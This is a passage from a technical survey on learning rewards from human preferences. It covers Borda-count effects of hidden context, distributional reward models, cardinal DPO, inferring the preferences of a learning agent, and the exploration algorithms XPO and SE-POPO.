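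Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the standard method, which fits Bradley-Terry rewards, instead ranks answers by Borda count if every pair of answers appears equally often and the reward model can give each answer any score. Borda count is a voting rule that scores an answer by its average chance of beating the others, like the score τ that Heckel and colleagues use for ranking.

The result can differ from both average utility and majority opinion. Suppose two groups of people compare three answers, and nobody makes mistakes:

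| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 60% of people | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Utility for 40% of people | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average utility | 6 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Average chance of beating another answer | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

A has by far the highest average utility and beats each of the other answers 60 per cent of the time. But B beats C every time, which gives B the highest Borda count, so the trained model prefers B. Without C in the data, A would come first. The choice between two answers can therefore depend on a third that almost nobody wants.

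People can also benefit from lying. If everyone in the larger group claimed to prefer C to B, B's score would fall to 0.4, and their favourite, A, would win.

Pooling does no harm if the hidden context adds random variation to each answer's utility, and this variation is independent and has the same distribution for every answer. The learned order then normally agrees with average utility. The Pell Grant example violates this condition because the value of the grant information varies far more between users than the value of other content does.

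Siththaranjan and colleagues address this problem by learning a distribution of utilities for each answer. In one version, each answer's utility has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the model predicts that a beats b with probability Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²)), where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function. A large σ indicates that people may disagree about the answer.

They tested the method on a dataset in which half the comparisons were judged on helpfulness and half on harmlessness, without telling the model which criterion applied to each. The answers explained 89% of the variation in utility on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the combined data. The method had therefore detected that the combined data mixed two criteria.

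They then tested the reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one on 25.1 per cent of these prompts. They also tested a version of their method that spreads probability over a fixed set of utility values. It preferred the harmful answer on 32.1 per cent of prompts when they scored answers by the mean, but on 13.4 per cent when they used the bottom 1 per cent of each distribution. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2 per cent, compared with 68.2 per cent for the standard model. The benefit therefore came from caution about answers people disagreed on. The test measured only which answers the reward models preferred, not what a chatbot trained on them would write.

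### Trade-offs between prompts

Rankings can be insufficient even when people agree. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) consider a developer with one consistent set of preferences and prove that no algorithm can always choose the best language model from rankings of the answers to each prompt.

The proof uses two models that differ only on two prompts:

1. Model 1 gives the better answer to the first prompt, and model 2 gives the better answer to the second.
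2. One possible developer cares more about the first prompt and so prefers model 1. Another cares more about the second prompt and prefers model 2.
3. Both developers rank the answers to each prompt in the same way, so they produce identical data.
4. Any algorithm must therefore choose the same model for both, and it is wrong for one of them.

For example, suppose two models answer the same three prompts. The first corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100. The second has better style on the other two, an improvement worth 0.2 on each. The second model wins on two of the three prompts but is worth far less.

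This is the earlier problem of sums, with prompts in place of steps. Comparing only answers to the same prompt doesn't determine each prompt's weight, which is how much a gap in quality on that prompt counts against gaps on others. These weights wouldn't matter if training could produce a model that gave the best answer to every prompt, but in practice training makes trade-offs between prompts. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out prompts during a DPO run and found that 27 per cent had a higher loss than at the start, although the average loss fell.

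### Do noisy choices supply the missing sizes?

The proof assumes that each comparison reveals only which answer is better. Supporters of standard training can reply that people sometimes pick the worse answer, and that under the Bradley-Terry model the frequency of these mistakes reveals how much better the other answer is.

This requires mistakes to depend on how much the difference matters, not just on how easy it is to see. Whitfill and Slocum compare correcting an obvious spelling error with correcting dangerous medical advice. People would choose the better answer almost every time in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally important.

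People must also be equally careful on every prompt. Suppose a medical improvement is worth 4 and a stylistic one is worth 1, but medical answers are harder to judge. If the care parameter β is 0.5 for the medical prompt and 2 for the stylistic one, β times the gap is 2 for both. The better answer then wins 88 per cent of the time on each prompt, so the comparisons don't reveal the fourfold difference in importance.

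Finally, there must be enough data to estimate the frequencies. Whitfill and Slocum object that real datasets usually contain only one comparison of any two answers. A reward model can partly make up for this by combining evidence from similar pairs, but its estimates then depend on how accurately it identifies which pairs are similar. Frequencies also remain a poor guide to very large gaps.

### Asking people for amounts

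Whitfill and Slocum propose asking people how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other. They collected more than 25,000 such judgements from five people, who reported that each judgement took about 6 to 10 per cent longer than an ordinary comparison. Nobody paid any money, and the method assumes that an extra dollar is always worth the same to a person. To make the amounts comparable between people, the researchers divided each person's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts.

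They also changed DPO so that the difference in reward between two answers has to match the stated amount, and called this version cardinal DPO (CDPO). On new pairs, its squared error in predicting the amounts was 56 per cent lower than that of ordinary DPO. Part of this advantage is to be expected, because only CDPO trains on the amounts. They also observed that the amounts didn't follow a logistic distribution and took this as evidence against the Bradley-Terry model. That evidence is weak, since the model describes a judge's mistakes on a given pair and doesn't restrict how reward differences vary between pairs.

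A more direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so people could say which model they preferred overall. CDPO favoured the preferred model in 90 per cent of 401 cases, and DPO did so in 83 per cent. The methods disagreed in 48 cases, and CDPO was right in 92 per cent of these.

In a simulation with a language model of 7 billion parameters, CDPO received the exact differences in reward and achieved a 50 per cent higher average reward than DPO. It was better after 2,000 training steps than DPO was after 14,000. With the amounts that people had stated, the gains were smaller:

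| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, for differences in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard test | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO and DPO had about the same overall accuracy, but CDPO did better on the pairs people cared about more and worse on style. The theory predicts this tradeoff when a model can't improve on every prompt at once. The low scores against GPT-4 show how small the model was, so it is still unclear how much a much stronger model would gain from CDPO.

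### A person who is still finding out

So far, the judge has known what they like, even if the agent didn't. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies someone who is still discovering what they like, such as a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. The viewer experiences the rewards, while a predictor sees only the viewer's choices and has to infer the rewards from those instead of from answers to questions.

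What the predictor can learn depends on how the viewer learns. If the viewer is modeled as a no-regret learner, whose average loss per choice shrinks towards zero, the predictor can find good choices by always guessing that the viewer's latest choice is the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the viewer's total regret after T choices is at most f(T), the predictor loses at most 1 + f(T) in total. For T = 10,000 and f(T) = √T, this is 101, or about 0.01 per guess. In an environment with several states, the predictor remembers the latest choice in each state, and the 1 in the bound becomes the number of states.

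But the predictor may learn nothing about the other options. Suppose the viewer watches only thrillers from the beginning. They may enjoy nothing else, or they may enjoy every genre equally. Their choices are identical and their regret is zero in both cases, so any estimate of the rewards must be far off in at least one of them, however many choices the predictor observes. If thrillers became unavailable, the predictor would have no basis for recommending another genre.

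The result is more positive for a viewer who keeps making mistakes of a known kind. At each step, this viewer chooses an option with probability proportional to e^(β·estimated reward), and the estimates approach the true rewards over time. The predictor infers the differences in reward from how often the viewer chooses each option. For example, if a viewer with β = 1 has chosen thrillers 60 per cent of the time, comedies 30 per cent and documentaries 10 per cent, then thrillers are worth ln 2 ≈ 0.69 more than comedies, and comedies ln 3 ≈ 1.10 more than documentaries.

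The viewer's early choices distort these counts but make up a shrinking share of the data. If the viewer's total estimation error after T choices grows as √T, the predictor's total error also grows roughly as √T, so its average error falls towards zero. The predictor has to know β, and the viewer must have tried every option. The bound is also inversely proportional to the smallest choice probability, so it would be a hundred times larger if the viewer chose documentaries once in 1,000 times instead of once in ten.

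Such a viewer keeps losing value even once they know exactly what they like, about 0.39 per choice on average with the percentages above. As with the error-free and noisy judges, someone who chooses perfectly reveals only which option is best, while someone who makes regular mistakes also reveals how much better it is than the others. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that their model of mistakes doesn't capture human limitations well, because it requires the person to learn the true value of every option.

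### Exploring the space of answers

Online training can only compare answers that the model writes. In the simplest version, online DPO, the current model writes both answers in each comparison. Xie and colleagues call this passive exploration because it relies on chance to produce new answers.

They prove that passive exploration can fail even with one prompt and two possible answers. If the reference model almost never gives the better answer, online DPO may need a number of comparisons exponential in 1/λ to discover it. For λ = 0.01, their result gives an example in which, with some fixed probability, every policy learned in the first 134,000 rounds falls short of the best by at least 1/8. A weaker penalty makes the guarantee worse because it is meant to allow answers further from the reference model, and online DPO has to find those answers first.

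Their algorithm, Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), repeats three steps:

1. The current model writes one answer and the reference model writes another.
2. The judge chooses between them.
3. The model is updated by DPO with an extra term that lowers the probability of the answers the reference model has written.

The extra term is a form of optimism. For the best policy π*, the formula behind DPO implies that

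λ ln(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) = r(x, y) − V*(x),

where V*(x) is the highest value achievable on the prompt, including the penalty. Giving the reference model's answers a low probability therefore amounts to assuming that V*(x) is high, so that much better answers exist. The model then tries other answers, and the comparisons show whether the assumption was right.

After T rounds, the loss of the best policy found is at most proportional to

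(V + R)·e^(2R)·√(C·ln|Π| / T),

up to logarithmic factors. R is the range of rewards, |Π| is the number of policies the model could represent, and V/λ limits how far the log-probability of any answer can move from the reference model's. C, the coverability, measures how well the best possible dataset could cover all these policies. It is at most 2 in the example with two answers, however rarely the reference model gives the better one. The bound has no factor that grows exponentially with 1/λ.

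The number of rounds needed for a given loss still grows exponentially with R. It contains the factor e^(4R), which is about 55 for R = 1 and 2 × 10¹⁷ for R = 10. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* attributes this to comparing new answers with the reference model's answers. Suppose the reference model's answer has a reward of 0, the current best answer 8 and a new one 10. In 10,000 comparisons with the reference answer, the current best would lose about three times on average and the new one less than once, so it takes thousands of comparisons to tell them apart. If the two are compared directly, the new answer wins 88 per cent of the time.

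The paper's algorithm, SE-POPO, therefore replaces the opponent at intervals. Within each interval, a fixed opponent supplies one answer in every pair, and the resulting model becomes the next opponent. The exploration bonus also changes to favour models that predict frequent wins over the opponent, rather than a high reward.

The proof relies on a bound that holds when the opponent is good enough. If an answer's reward is at most 1 higher than that of the opponent's answer, then its reward is below the best answer's by at most 20R times the difference between the best answer's chance of beating the opponent and its own. This bound keeps the number of comparisons polynomial in R.

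In a preliminary experiment, Xie and colleagues found that XPO could match versions of DPO with passive or heuristic exploration while using significantly fewer comparisons. The SE-POPO paper reports better results than methods with and without exploration, including on public benchmarks. But XPO's guarantee assumes that the algorithm finds the best solution of each training problem, and Xie and colleagues expect this to become harder as λ shrinks. The benefit of deliberate exploration may also be small if the starting model already writes varied answers, as in *Random Is Hard to Beat*.

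The guarantees also assume that one Bradley-Terry reward describes all the choices. When people disagree, how an algorithm explores can change which answer it ranks first. In the example with two groups of people, B ranked first when every pair appeared equally often. An algorithm that discarded C early and mostly compared A with B would rank A first, since A wins 60 per cent of those comparisons.
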